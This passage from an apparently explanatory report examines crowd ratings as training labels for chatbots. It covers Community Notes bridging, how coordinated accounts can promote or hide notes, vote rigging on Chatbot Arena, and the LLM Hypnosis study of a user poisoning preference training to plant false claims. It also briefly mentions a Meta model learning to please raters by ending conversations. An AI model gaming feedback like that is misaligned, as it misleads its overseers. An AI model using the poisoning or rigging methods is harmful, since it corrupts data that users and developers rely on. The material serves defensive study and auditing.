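The criteria may prove more useful than the amendments. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) released about 15,000 criteria covering 986 prompts. The team prepared some in advance for participants to rate, and participants wrote the others. For a question about universal basic income, participants wanted answers to include evidence from real trials and arguments on both sides. For one about the economics of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion was that the answer avoid moral or religious commentary, and another was that it include Islamic context. A ranking would not have shown that conflict, because it records which answer people preferred but not what they wanted it to include.

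Participants rated each criterion from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this). An answer earns points for every criterion that it meets:

points = average rating × (number of raters)^(1/4)

The second factor gives more weight to criteria that more people rated, but it grows slowly. In this version of the score, a criterion that 16 people rate 5 on average gets 5 × 2 = 10 points. A new criterion has only its writer's rating, because no other participant saw it, and it also gets 10 points if that rating is 10.

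Hitzig and colleagues also made a shorter list for each prompt, with up to four highly rated criteria that don't conflict. They tested both lists on new answers to 140 prompts, with 982 people, about 300 of whom had not taken part before. When two answers had different scores, an individual preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time. The scores matched the crowd's average ranking on about 75% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The criteria therefore predict a crowd's preference better than an individual's, as expected when people want different things.

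The short list predicted the crowd's order as well as the long one did, so it is attractive as a set of training rules. But the team warns that it often reflects the dominant views among participants. This stage can drop a minority's criteria, just as a vote can override its preferences, and stating the remaining criteria in plain language doesn't restore the ones that were dropped. Anthropic's approach of selecting rules with support across groups would address this better, though it can't resolve a direct conflict such as the one over religious context.

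### What immediate approval can label

A quick reaction is most reliable when the user is the best judge of the reply and can judge it immediately. Someone who asked for a joke knows whether it was funny. Users can also tell whether a reply was too long, too stiff or in the wrong format, and a broad crowd will notice these faults in more situations than a small team of contractors could. Even for these qualities, it matters how heavily training weights the reactions, since Meta's model learned to please people partly by ending conversations.

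Thumbs-down ratings are useful for detecting problems, even if a developer doesn't train on them. OpenAI observes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and a developer can have people investigate a sudden cluster of them. Reactions can also help developers compare two versions of a chatbot before release. Han and colleagues recommend using their reward model this way only alongside separate checks for helpfulness, factuality and safety, because it mainly measures positive tone.

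Immediate approval is a poor label for accuracy. A user who asks about the safe dose of a drug usually doesn't know it, so a heart shows only that the answer sounded right. Users also rate advice on money, health or relationships before they see its consequences. For computer code, the model's developer can wait to collect the rating until the user has run it, which makes a thumbs-up much better evidence. Refusals also need a separate label, because users have reason to dislike a refusal whether or not it was right.

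On disputed political questions, pooled approval has the same weakness as any vote count, and private conversations make it worse. People who ask a chatbot about immigration mostly rate answers to their own questions, phrased in their own way. A model that agrees with each of them can get good ratings from both sides without writing an answer that both would accept. Developers who want cross-viewpoint approval therefore have to show the same answer to people who disagree with each other, as Community Notes does with its notes.

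## How coordinated groups distort the labels

Vote counts, reliability weights and bridging all work best when raters report their own opinions. A coordinated group is a set of raters or accounts that give prearranged ratings in order to change a label. The number of accounts the group needs depends on how the developer combines the ratings.

### How many accounts it takes

In the three-answer table, 76 of the 80 people in group A and 4 of the 20 in group B approve of answer 1. Answer 2 has 52 approvals in group A and 14 in group B, so answer 1 wins a vote count by 80 to 66. To put answer 2 ahead, a coordinated group needs to add 15 accounts that approve answer 2 and reject answer 1, which makes the count 81 to 80.

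Answer 2 already wins under the bridging rules, so suppose a different coordinated group wants answer 1 to win. Its four accounts rated earlier items the way group B does, so the algorithm places them in group B. They then all approve answer 1 and reject answer 2. Group B now appears to have 24 members, of whom 8 (33%) approve answer 1 and 14 (58%) approve answer 2. Because both groups have equal influence, answer 1 now wins with a score of (95% + 33%) / 2 = 64%, while answer 2 scores (65% + 58%) / 2 = 62%.

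The table shows how many accounts it takes to put answer 1 ahead of answer 2 under each bridging rule.

| Rule | Accounts that pass as group B | Accounts that pass as group A |
|---|---|---|
| Line at zero | 4 | 33 |
| Product | 6 | 107 |
| Minimum | 11 | 181 |

Bridging stops a group from winning by numbers alone, but it gives more influence to anyone who can pass as a member of the smaller group. If the two groups had 50 members each and the same approval rates, coordinated raters would need eight accounts in group B to change the winner, instead of the four they need when group B is smaller.

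In this example, putting answer 1 ahead takes the most accounts under the minimum, because answer 1's popularity in group A doesn't help it. The accounts have to make it more popular than answer 2 within group B, where it trails by 14 votes to 4. But the minimum is the weakest rule against a group that only wants to hide an answer. Suppose a developer accepts any answer that scores at least 50%. Nine accounts that pass as group B and reject answer 2 would cut its approval there from 70% to 48%, so the minimum would exclude it. Excluding it would take 21 accounts under the line and 33 under a vote count.

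These calculations leave out X's extra conditions. One of these, a limit on the note factor, would exclude answer 1 for leaning too far to one side until ten accounts had joined group B.

### Manufactured disagreement

Coordinated accounts can pass as the other side because the algorithm calculates rater factors from past ratings, so anyone who controls an account's ratings can influence where the algorithm places it. Selvam and colleagues tested this in a simulation with X's public data. They gave 100 invented accounts rating histories meant to spread them along the viewpoint axis, and the accounts ended up between −0.4 and 0.4, well into both sides. When accounts like these all approve one note, the algorithm counts their approval as agreement between opponents.

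The team then took every note less than two weeks old (X locks the status of older ones) and estimated how many added ratings would lift its score above the 0.40 threshold. The table shows the share of notes for which fewer than ten ratings were enough. That share depends on how far from zero the added accounts can be.

| Note's score before the added ratings | Accounts between −0.4 and 0.4 | Accounts between −1 and 1 |
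|---|---|---|
| Below −0.05 (rated not helpful) | 0% | 0% |
| Below 0.13 (lowest quarter of notes) | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Below 0.24 (lower half of notes) | 7.0% | 10.7% |
| Below 0.40 (all notes under the threshold) | 27.2% | 31.6% |

The better-supported figure for the lower half is 7.0%. The paper's headline figure of 10.7% relies on accounts at positions that the simulated accounts did not reach. Notes just under the threshold are much more vulnerable to manipulation than notes raters clearly disliked. Since accurate notes can also score low, these percentages measure how easily a group could change a label, not how many false notes it could publish.

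Selvam and colleagues estimate the cost at $30.50 per note. That covers ten accounts, each with a verified phone number at $3 a month, and ten ratings at five cents of labour each. It leaves out the ratings used to position the accounts, 100 per account in the simulation, which would add $50 at the same rate. X also requires accounts to be at least six months old. A political campaign or a large company could easily afford several times the estimate, and could use the same accounts on more than one note, although repeated joint ratings are easier to detect.

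The study covers only the central formula, without X's other safeguards, and treats each note as if nobody else would rate it again. On the live site, a note that appears attracts more ratings, which may cause it to be hidden again. The study may also overstate how many added ratings are needed, because the team chose them one at a time, always picking the most effective next one, and a better combination might need fewer. Five of the seven authors work or have worked on Community Notes, and X has since changed its algorithm in response. A developer who copied only the published formula to score chatbot answers would have the same weakness without X's other safeguards.

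### How a rejection can raise a score

Selvam and colleagues also found that a "not helpful" rating can raise a note's score. This can happen because the algorithm fits a line through the ratings and uses the line's height at zero, called the note intercept, as the score.

Suppose 40 people of average generosity, all at −0.5 on the viewpoint axis, rate a note helpful. With X's penalties, the note scores about 0.26. The line slopes down from left to right because the penalties lead the algorithm to attribute much of this one-sided approval to viewpoint. Then someone at −1 rates the note "not helpful". This rating pulls down the left end of the line and flattens it, which raises its height at zero, the note's score, to about 0.31. A "helpful" rating from the same person would have raised the score only to 0.27.

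Because people further to the left like the note less, the algorithm in effect extrapolates that people further to the right like it more, even though nobody on the right has rated it. This happens only when the existing raters are tightly clustered on one side and the new rater is further out on the same side. X's requirement of four "helpful" ratings from each side would also stop this particular note from appearing. But a reward model trained on raw intercepts would still be learning from a score that can move in the wrong direction.

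### Hiding accurate notes

A group that wants to publish a note has to make it look as if both sides support it. Hiding a note is often easier, because the note fails if support from either side falls short. Selvam and colleagues ran their calculation in reverse and found that a handful of added ratings brought many displayed notes below the threshold.

Notes with few ratings are the most vulnerable. In the earlier example, both sides rate a note 0.6 higher than the model would expect for a note with an intercept of zero. With 30 ratings, the note scores 0.6 × 30 / (30 + 10) = 0.45. Three "not helpful" ratings, spread evenly across viewpoints, reduce that to 0.39. (X sometimes keeps showing a note until its score drops below 0.39, which would take four.) If the note had 100 ratings, it would take 22 such ratings to bring its score below 0.40.

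Truong and colleagues simulated suppression across a whole platform, with 10,750 raters and 20,000 notes. Dishonest raters behaved normally except when a note deserved to appear and favoured the side they wanted to silence, in which case they rated it as if it were unhelpful. Once about 5% of raters were dishonest, the algorithm began to withhold more of the targeted side's notes than of the others. At about 20%, it withheld all of the targeted side's notes that deserved to appear. The share of that side's notes on display fell from around 20% to around 1%, while the other side's notes were almost unaffected.

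If a developer collected 1,000 notes favouring each side from the simulated platform as training data, about 200 of the notes favouring one side would be labelled helpful, but only about ten of those favouring the other. A model trained on these labels could learn that corrections of one party's claims are rarely helpful, even though the notes for both sides were equally good.

The share of dishonest raters needed to hide notes depends on the other raters. Hiding 90% of the targeted notes took between 5% and 19% of raters, with fewer needed when the honest raters were polarised. The algorithm also tended to be easier to manipulate when raters habitually rated notes from their own side or habitually rated notes from the opposing side.

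Dishonest raters did even more harm when they voted down every note that deserved to appear, whichever side it favoured. When they made up about 12% of all raters, the algorithm withheld every note that deserved to appear and displayed only notes that did not. X's filter for raters who often depart from the consensus caught most of them while they were rare. Once there were enough of them to change the results, their ratings matched the consensus, and the filter no longer removed them.

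Truong and colleagues generated the ratings from the same formula that the algorithm uses, so the simulation may miss ways that real people depart from that formula. They also assumed that dishonest raters could always tell which notes deserved to appear. On a platform with 1.15 million raters, a 20% share would be about 230,000 accounts. But a real group could need far fewer, because it could concentrate on the few notes it cared about, while the simulated raters spread their ratings over the whole site. On a note with 50 ratings, 20% is ten accounts, which is close to the numbers in Selvam's study.

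### Cases on live platforms

Indicator's *Inside a pro-Conservative influence operation on Community Notes* describes what may be the first documented case of systematic political manipulation of the system. During the 2024 British election, five accounts worked to remove notes from 84 posts by Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and others connected to the Conservative Party. They wrote "No Note Needed" notes, which argue that a post is not misleading, sometimes with identical text. They also voted against 97% of the corrective notes on those posts. Two of the accounts were active almost exclusively during the election.

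The posts lost visible notes more often than usual, though the group did not always succeed. Indicator could not determine who ran the accounts, and acknowledges that some of their objections were correct. The matching text is good evidence that the accounts coordinated, but it is harder to tell how many notes would have survived without them, because displayed notes often disappear anyway.

Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026), in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, found that 30.2% of the 43,782 notes X displayed between late 2022 and mid-2024 later lost their helpful status. Notes were more likely to disappear if they were on posts about politics or health, or on posts by influential users. The posts in the British case were political and came from a prime minister and his party, so a fair comparison would use notes on similar posts rather than the average for the whole site.

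The notes that disappeared had about 201 ratings each, compared with 175 for those that stayed, so lack of interest doesn't explain the disappearances. Chuai and colleagues compared ratings in short intervals before and after each note was first displayed, using past ratings to identify people whose views were similar or opposed to those of the note's author. Ratings surged once a note was displayed, and people with similar views became more supportive while people with opposing views became more negative. The team estimated what would have happened without this shift and found that opponents' negative ratings accounted for a substantial part of the disappearances.

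These data can't distinguish a coordinated group from honest partisans who see a note for the first time and dislike it, or show whether the note deserved to disappear. X may first display a note based on a few dozen early ratings, and later ratings may correct a mistake. Treating every lost status as sabotage would therefore keep some bad notes among the positive examples, while treating it as a correction would let a hostile group remove good ones.

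Sometimes too few facts are available to tell whether raters coordinated, as in a case from India. Indicator relayed a report by Logically Facts about a misleading post that accused Rahul Gandhi, a leader of the Congress party, of calling all Hindus violent. Nine days later the post still had no visible note, because some raters had claimed that it didn't need one. They may have organised this or simply agreed with the post.

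The false claim about Spencer Pratt's votes in Los Angeles led to the same outcome with no sign of coordination. DiResta found 51 notes that correctly rejected the claim, and X displayed none of them, although they had plenty of ratings and even the Trump administration's prosecutor in Los Angeles had called the claim false. Estimates of coordination based on the number of blocked notes will therefore be too high.

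### Exaggeration in preference training

A method is strategyproof if no rater gains by misreporting a preference. Bridging rules are not strategyproof, because someone in group A can gain influence by rating earlier items like a member of group B. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) proved that two other training methods also fail this test, both of which developers might choose because they account for differences between people. One estimates each rater's preferences separately and maximises a cautious estimate of the average benefit. The other, MaxMin-RLHF, is built around the worst-served group.

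A labeller can exaggerate a preference even when they can only choose between two answers. For example, nine labellers mildly prefer answer A and choose it over B 60% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that corresponds to a score gap of ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.41 in favour of A. A tenth labeller prefers B just as mildly. If everyone is honest, A has the higher average score. But if the tenth labeller chooses B 99% of the time, the formula gives a gap of ln(0.99 / 0.01) = 4.60 in favour of B. The other nine gaps add up to only 3.65, so B now has the higher average. This happens because the formula treats more consistent choices as a stronger preference.

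The proof uses a more extreme version. One labeller strongly disagrees with all the others and pretends to care intensely about some feature of the answers that doesn't matter to anybody. For instance, if the answers this labeller wants are also the only ones with footnotes, pretending to care about footnotes pushes the model towards those answers. In the worst case, the trained model delivers almost none of the average benefit that the best possible model would, however many labels the developer collects.

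Kleine Buening and colleagues proved this last result only for the method that maximises the average. The result also describes a worst case, in which the labeller's wishes, the other labellers' preferences and the available answers combine to do the most harm. They did not estimate how often that happens.

In the worst case, any strategyproof method with k labellers achieves no more than 1/k of the best achievable average benefit. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory, which implies that a strategyproof rule must either always follow one particular voter or always choose between the same two options. Either kind of rule can give very poor results, because everyone else may want the opposite of what that voter wants, or both options may be bad. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest a partial remedy based on medians, but it needs extra assumptions about the range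 of behaviour that the model can learn.

Wojtowicz and colleagues reached a more encouraging result in August 2026 by restricting what labellers can report. They proved that nobody can gain by lying if the method records only which of two answers each person prefers on each question, and settles each question by a rule under which an extra vote for an answer can never hurt it. Labellers can't exaggerate because they don't report how strongly they prefer an answer, and voting for the answer they like less can only make the result worse for them.

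Ordinary RLHF, which pools everyone's labels, approaches this rule as labellers become more consistent. In the example with ten labellers, honest labels would favour A 58% of the time. When the tenth labeller always seems certain, A's share falls to 54%, but A stays ahead. Pooling limits each person's influence to their share of the labels. The method that estimates individual preferences is easier to manipulate because it responds to how strongly each person seems to feel.

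That same insensitivity caused the problem in the Pell Grant example, and Wojtowicz and colleagues show that the loss can be just as severe in their setting. Letting a randomly chosen person decide each question is strategyproof, but it can achieve a vanishing fraction of the best total benefit when a few people care a great deal about something and a large majority leans slightly the other way. On four real datasets, including Community Alignment, the loss was limited because preferences did not follow that pattern. Ignoring intensity may fail the people with the most at stake, but a developer who counts it has to accept some exaggeration.

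The result depends on the same fixed list of features as the rest of the method, and on the developer setting each person's weight before seeing any reports. Most importantly, it covers only a person who reports under a single identity. The 15 accounts that overturned the vote count could all belong to one person who honestly preferred answer 2 and lied only about how many people shared that preference.

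### Rigged votes in public rankings

A higher Chatbot Arena ranking can be worth a lot to a company. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) uses an offline copy of the site to test how many false votes would change the ranking. With no bot protection or other defences in place, roughly a thousand votes were enough to promote a chosen model or demote its competitors. The researchers worked with the Arena's developers, who have since made such attacks more expensive.

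*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) gives an even lower figure. In its experiments, which started from about 1.7 million historical votes on 129 models, a few hundred new votes could improve a model's position. The most efficient strategies also used votes in contests between other models, which can change the promoted model's rank because the Bradley-Terry formula links all the models' scores.

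A thousand votes are less than 0.1% of the dataset's 1.7 million, but they are a much larger share of the votes on a single model, which took part in about 26,000 contests on average. If a model wins half of its contests against equally strong opponents, a thousand extra wins raise its win rate from 50% to about 52% and its rating by about 13 points. On a leaderboard as crowded as the Arena's, that could easily move a model up a few places.

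Both experiments used offline data, so they did not affect the real rankings, but they also did not test whether the site's operators would have noticed the false votes. They show what a group could do if the site had no defences, not that anyone has rigged the Arena. False votes would probably do less harm in general training data than in a ranking. A thousand false comparisons among 1.7 million would hardly change a reward model's overall scoring, but they could reorder two models whose scores are close.

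### Poisoned feedback from a single user

False labels are more dangerous when they all concern one narrow subject. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an ordinary user, who can't edit the training data or write the model's answers, could plant a false claim in a model through prompts and votes. The user's prompts can lead the model to write an answer that contains the claim, and the user can then vote for that answer. If the developer later trains on these votes, the model may repeat the claim to other users who ask about the subject.

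The team first tested whether preference training could teach facts, since many people thought that it mainly changed tone and style. They put false examples directly into the training data, which a user could not do. The model then chose the false statement in 97% of multiple-choice questions and repeated it in 93% of open-ended ones. Its score on a short test of general knowledge and reasoning only fell from 63.2% to 62.9%, so a developer who checked only general ability would not have noticed the problem.

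Hillel and colleagues report that the attack also worked when they did only what an ordinary user can do. A few hundred interactions could teach a model about an animal that doesn't exist, or make it produce false financial news or insecure code. The attack worked with two common training methods, one using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and the other using pairs of answers.

The experiments simulated the feedback process with two models of about 7 billion parameters, much smaller than the leading chatbots. In the test with invented animals, 200 of the 2,000 training examples were malicious, a larger share than one user could supply for a popular product. In a training set of a million examples, like the one Meta built from Love reactions, 200 would be 0.02%. Hillel and colleagues cite other research suggesting that the number of malicious examples matters more than their share. If that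 holds for user feedback, a larger pool of honest ratings would protect a model less than developers might expect.

Honest ratings can outweigh a false one only if they concern the same claim. Thousands of people may rate answers about a well-known politician, but a hostile user who praises a false story about an obscure company may be the only person rating answers about that company that month.

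## Protecting and auditing the labels

A developer can hinder a coordinated group when raters sign up, when they choose what to rate, when software checks for suspicious patterns, and when a formula turns ratings into a label. Most of these defences also slow down honest raters or keep some of them out.

### Admission

According to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025), contributors on X need at least six months of activity on the site, a verified phone number and a clean record. Meta accepts only adults whose accounts are more than six months old, but lets them use two-factor authentication instead of a phone number.

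The waiting period stops people from opening accounts in response to a news story, but they can still open them well before an election. Selvam and colleagues estimate that phone numbers make up nearly all of the cost of changing one note. Two-factor authentication may be cheaper to get around, since one phone can usually produce login codes for many accounts.

Stricter checks, such as requiring older accounts or accepting fewer phone carriers, would raise the cost of an attack, but Selvam and colleagues point out that they would also exclude legitimate contributors. People who share a phone or have just joined would be among the first excluded. In a bridging system, losing honest contributors can cancel the benefit of the checks. In the three-answer example, a coordinated group needed four accounts that passed as members of group B to put answer 1 ahead of answer 2. If a stricter check kept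 out half of group B's 20 honest members, two accounts would be enough, so the attack would cost the same as before even if each account cost twice as much.

Making each rating slower is a worse defense. A ten-second puzzle would add only about 50 cents to the cost of ten false ratings, but solving one for each of the 127 million ratings in X's data would have taken volunteers about 350,000 hours.

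### Inviting raters at random

Coordinated accounts can concentrate on one note because X lets contributors choose what they rate. If only a random 1% of contributors could rate each note, a group would need 100 accounts, on average, for every one that received an invitation. For ten ratings:

accounts needed = ratings needed / sampling rate = 10 / 0.01 = 1,000

At $3 a month each, phone numbers for 1,000 accounts would cost $3,000 a month, instead of $30 for ten. The group would still have only about a 54% chance of getting at least ten accounts invited, and would need nearly 1,600 accounts to raise that chance to 95%. But the same accounts would also receive invitations for other notes, so a group with many targets could spread the cost across them.

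X lets everyone rate notes because barring the other 99% would leave many notes with too few ratings. It also requests ratings from contributors, through notifications and a tab that shows ten posts at a time, and uses these ratings as a check. Community Notes' *Needs Your Help ranking* describes the tab as a way to get people with diverse perspectives to rate each note. In response to Selvam's study, X added the population-sample filter, which calculates a note's score from the requested ratings alone and compares it with the score from all ratings. X doesn't show the note if the difference exceeds a set limit.

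Suppose a note has 40 honest ratings, split evenly between the two sides. On average, they are 0.45 higher than the model would predict for a note with an intercept of zero. X's penalty has the same effect as adding ten ratings that match that prediction, so the note scores 0.45 × 40 / 50 = 0.36. Eight accounts spread across both sides then falsely rate it helpful, which raises the score to 0.40, the threshold for display. If X had requested 20 of the honest ratings and none of the false ones, the requested ratings alone would give 0.45 × 20 / 30 = 0.30. The gap of 0.10 between the two scores is suspicious, but a gap of 0.06 existed before the attack because the penalty has more effect on a smaller sample. A developer who copies this method should correct for sample size, or the filter may block honest notes.

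As Selvam and colleagues describe it, the filter can only withhold notes. It doesn't help an accurate note that a coordinated group has voted down.

Invitations are also less useful when few honest people accept them. Suppose 200 of 10,000 raters are hostile, and the developer invites a random 1% of the pool, made up of 98 honest raters and two hostile ones. If a fifth of the honest raters and both hostile ones respond, the hostile share rises from 2% of the pool to about 9% of the ratings. If the developer instead selects people for their apparent viewpoint, accounts that imitate the smaller side will receive more than their share of invitations.

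Waiting for requested ratings can also delay a system that is already slow.

Random assignment is easier for a developer who pays raters, because the developer decides what they see. Chatbot users rate answers to their own prompts, so the developer would have to send a sample of those answers to other raters before training on them. The developer would first have to remove personal details or get the user's permission.

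### Finding raters who vote together

X also checks ratings after people submit them. It searches for raters whose behaviour is unusually similar, then either drops their ratings or recalculates scores without them to find the notes that change most. A separate check recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters. Notes that score too low in this check have to wait for more ratings.

Accounts that imitate diversity easily meet X's requirement of "helpful" ratings from both sides, because the group has already placed accounts on each side and at most has to add a few more. A single attack should also get past the activity check, since an account that has given 100 ratings to establish its position is far less active than the top 0.1%. Selvam and colleagues consider the search for similar raters the most direct defence. A group that uses its accounts once may escape detection, but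 the pattern becomes clearer each time the same accounts rate the same notes. To stay hidden, the group has to rotate its accounts, so it needs more of them.

Honest people can look coordinated too, because they don't choose notes at random. Two supporters of the same party who follow the same war will rate many of the same notes in the same way. If they each rated 100 notes chosen at random from 100,000, they would have only about a one-in-ten chance of sharing even one, so a test that assumes random choice would treat ten shared notes as strong evidence of coordination. A fairer test compares each pair with other pairs who have similar views, languages and levels of activity.

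Excluding the most active raters can also remove many useful contributions, especially in a volunteer project like OpenAssistant, where a few enthusiasts did a large share of the work. X sensibly asks for more ratings when a note depends on its most active raters, instead of permanently discarding their ratings.

### Giving more influence to better raters

The simplest change to the scoring formula is to raise the threshold. If X raised it from 0.40 to 0.45, the group in the earlier example would need 22 accounts instead of eight. But a good note that both sides rated 0.6 above expectation would need 30 ratings instead of 20, and one rated 0.45 above expectation would never qualify.

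A developer can instead give more weight to raters with a good record. X already excludes people whose early ratings often differ from the eventual verdict. According to Community Notes' *Contributor scores*, a rating generally counts towards a person's record only if it came before the note's first verdict, so nobody can build a good record by agreeing with published verdicts. But after accounting for viewpoints, the core formula gives everyone who passes this filter equal influence on a note's score.

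Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, add one number per rater to X's formula:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + ρ_u × i_n + f_u × f_n

The new number, ρ_u, is the rater's quality sensitivity, which measures how closely their ratings follow the note intercept, i_n. If it is 1 for everyone, the formula is the same as X's. A rater with a sensitivity of 0.5 has half the usual influence on a note's score.

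To estimate it, the algorithm removes the effects of general generosity and viewpoint from each rating and compares the remainder with the note intercept:

ρ_u = (Σ (remainder × i_n) + λ) / (Σ i_n² + λ)

The sums cover every note the person has rated, and any negative result becomes zero. The penalty λ, about 2.2 in the team's main experiment, keeps sensitivity close to 1 for a person who has rated few notes. If someone rates every note helpful, the remainders are almost zero because the formula attributes the ratings to generosity. If the squared note intercepts average 0.1, this person's sensitivity falls to about 0.85 after four notes and 0.18 after 100. The algorithm then recalculates the note intercepts with the new weights and repeats the process for five rounds.

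This resembles Dawid and Skene's method, but it removes disagreement explained by viewpoint before assessing the rater. Goyal and colleagues also tried giving more weight to raters whose behaviour was easy to predict, but this favoured extreme partisans. Quality sensitivity had only a slight negative correlation with the strength of a rater's viewpoint (−0.075), and its average was similar on both sides.

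The team tested the method on 45 million ratings of notes on political posts, from the six months before the 2024 US presidential election. The median rater's influence hardly changed, while the bottom 1% had less than half the usual influence and the top 1% had at least 1.45 times the usual influence. Sensitivity appears to be a real trait, at least in active raters. The team split each person's ratings in half at random and estimated sensitivity from each half. The two estimates had a correlation of 0.89 among people with at least 500 ratings, but only 0.33 among those with 20 to 50.

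The new method needed 26–40% fewer ratings to reach the same accuracy, such as about 15 instead of 20, or 96 instead of 160. A developer could therefore label items sooner or label more of them. "Accuracy" here means how close a note's score was to the score the same method gave it a few days later, once it had more ratings. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that a method could do well on this test by settling quickly on the wrong answer. The test also covered only notes that eventually received at least 200 ratings, so it is weaker evidence about obscure ones.

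In simulated data with known note quality, the new method also had 6% less error than X's formula when every rater was honest and 37% less when half of them ignored quality. But the team generated these ratings from a formula very similar to the new method's, which favours that method.

To test against coordinated groups, Goyal and colleagues formed 100 groups of existing raters with established records. Each group rated well-supported notes from the other side "not helpful". The table converts the results into how far a targeted note's score typically moved, in standard deviations of note scores.

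| Raters in each group | X's formula | Quality-sensitive formula | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 4% |
| 20 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 16% |
| 40 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 22% |
| 80 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 17% |

The paper reports larger reductions, of 8% to 39%, because it uses squared distances. On either measure, the protection is weakest against groups of ten, about the size that Selvam's study found could change many notes. Each member of such a group gave only ten false ratings, compared with at least 50 earlier ratings, so the false ratings had little effect on the member's record.

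Accounts that imitate diverse viewpoints might lose even less influence. Selvam's team had each account choose the rating that an ordinary person with its assigned viewpoint would probably give, and that prediction includes the note intercept. The accounts would therefore seem to track quality until they all backed the target note. Goyal and colleagues didn't test this attack, though they accept that someone could build a good reputation through honest ratings and then exploit it.

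They also discuss giving new raters no influence until they earn it. This would make new accounts less useful to an attacker, but each note would probably need more ratings early on. Another risk is that an expert who spots an error that both sides miss will look insensitive to quality. The team expects such experts to regain influence as others learn the truth, but if a misconception persists, the method will keep favouring the raters who share it.

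### Limiting the reward for exaggeration

Quality sensitivity assumes a common standard of quality. But preference labels often record differences in values. In those cases, a developer may want to stop people from exaggerating without judging who is right. Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a median-based method for this.

This method, like that of Wojtowicz and colleagues, describes answers by a fixed list of features, such as candour and length. It estimates how much each labeller values each feature and gives each estimate a range, because the labels are limited. It then takes the median of the labellers' values for each feature. Finally, it chooses the model that performs best under the least favourable medians the ranges allow.

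Suppose five labellers value candour at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The average and the median are both 3. If the last labeller pretends to value it at 50, the average rises to 12, but the median stays at 3. This labeller wants to raise the median, but could only lower it, by claiming to value candour at less than 3.

The proof handles one feature at a time, so it assumes the developer can adjust each feature independently. If adding detail always makes an answer longer, someone who wants detail might gain by pretending to like length.

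Uncertainty in the estimates leaves some room for manipulation, so the method is only approximately strategyproof. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the most that a labeller can gain by lying is proportional to:

κ × √(d / n)

Here d is the number of features, n is the number of labels from each person, and κ is larger when a person's labels give little information about some kinds of behaviour the model could learn. Four times as many labels per person would halve this limit.

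The trained model may also fall short of the best possible average benefit. For a given quality of coverage, the proof limits this shortfall to something proportional to:

√(d / k) + k × √(d / n)

where k is the number of labellers. The first part comes from using the median instead of the average, and it shrinks as more people take part. The second comes from errors in estimating each person's values, and it grows with the number of people unless each of them supplies more labels. With ten times as many labellers, keeping the second part constant would take 100 times as many labels from each person, or 1,000 times as many in total. This is an upper limit, so a real system might need far fewer. But the guarantee is better suited to a small panel whose members each label a great deal than to a broad crowd whose members each click a few times.

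With enough labellers and labels, this guarantee is still far better than the 1/k limit on fully strategyproof methods. The team proved that limit without the extra assumption about features.

The median also doesn't reflect strong feelings in a minority. In the Pell Grant example, mentioning the grant raises the average benefit but leaves the median user slightly worse off, so this method would leave the grant out. The performance guarantee holds only if the median approaches the average as the number of labellers grows, which would never happen here.

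The proof covers only rewards that depend linearly on the features. Kleine Buening and colleagues leave more complex reward models, like those behind chatbots, to future work. The guarantee also covers only a single labeller, so someone who controls many accounts can still move the median.

### Publishing the code and the ratings

X publishes the code and data behind Community Notes so that anyone can audit them. X also accepts documentation changes from outsiders and is looking for ways to let them test whether a change to the algorithm would improve notes.

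Other companies can reuse the work too, as Meta did. Goyal's team tested its new formula on real ratings without needing special access, and Selvam's study led to a new safeguard on the live site.

Attackers get the same benefits. They can calculate where every account sits on the viewpoint axis and test an attack on their own computers. X releases ratings 48 hours late, which hides what people think of the newest notes, but Selvam and colleagues got around the delay by training a small model to predict a note's intercept and factor from its text. Processing the text of every note cost at most $20. X's terms forbid outsiders from training models on this text, but that rule is more likely to deter an honest auditor than someone who already runs fake accounts.

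Publishing the data seems worth the risk. If it were private, attackers could still learn by trial and error from which notes appear, while outsiders would have almost no way to check the results. A developer can keep some details private until the verdict, such as who has been invited to rate an item, and then publish them.

Chatbot companies have a better reason for secrecy, because their ratings are attached to private conversations. But matrix factorisation uses only the rating and the identities of the rater and the item. A company could publish the ratings with random identifiers for raters and items, without the text of the conversations, and outsiders could still check how it calculated the scores. It would first have to make sure that nobody could identify users from their rating patterns.

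### An audit before training

The developer should audit the ratings before training, whether or not outsiders can see them. This requires keeping each individual rating, along with a record of who gave it, when, how that person joined the pool, and whether they chose the item or were invited to rate it.

The developer can begin the audit by calculating, for every label, each group's approval rate and how many of its members rated the item. A high bridging score means little if one side has only two raters. The calculation should also separate new accounts from established ones. In the earlier attack on the three-answer example, four hostile accounts raised answer 1's apparent approval in group B from 20% to 33%.

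The developer can then count how many added ratings would flip each label, using the same calculation as Selvam and colleagues. The count should cover flips in both directions, because a group might hide good items as well as promote bad ones. Where people choose what they rate, a small group could easily flip a label that needs fewer than ten added ratings. A label based on four ratings is safer if the developer assigned the raters at random. The drawback of dropping every fragile label is that the remaining labels will come mostly from popular items.

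Another test removes one set of raters at a time and recalculates the labels. The sets should include accounts that often vote together, people from the same recruitment source, accounts that joined in the same week, and the most active raters. Removing a whole political side is less informative, because a bridging score should change when one side is missing.

The developer should compare ratings from people who chose to rate an item with ratings from people invited at random. If the dataset has no invited ratings, the developer can collect some for a sample of items. Some differences will be due to chance. The developer can estimate how many by splitting the invited raters in half and counting how often the two halves produce different labels.

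The developer can leave out individual labels that fail, but should reject the whole set if removing a single cluster of accounts changes more labels than the developer can tolerate being wrong. For example, if the developer can tolerate errors in 5% of labels and removing a cluster of 40 accounts changes 8%, those accounts have too much control over the training data.

The other is a consistent political difference between volunteers and invited raters. Suppose the developer compares the two groups' labels on 500 items, 250 favouring each side, and finds 60 disagreements. If the volunteers' label helps the same side in 45 of those 60 cases, the pattern is very unlikely to be due to chance. The volunteers may be coordinated, or they may know more about the subject. The developer should not train on the labels until experts have checked a sample and found out which group is right.

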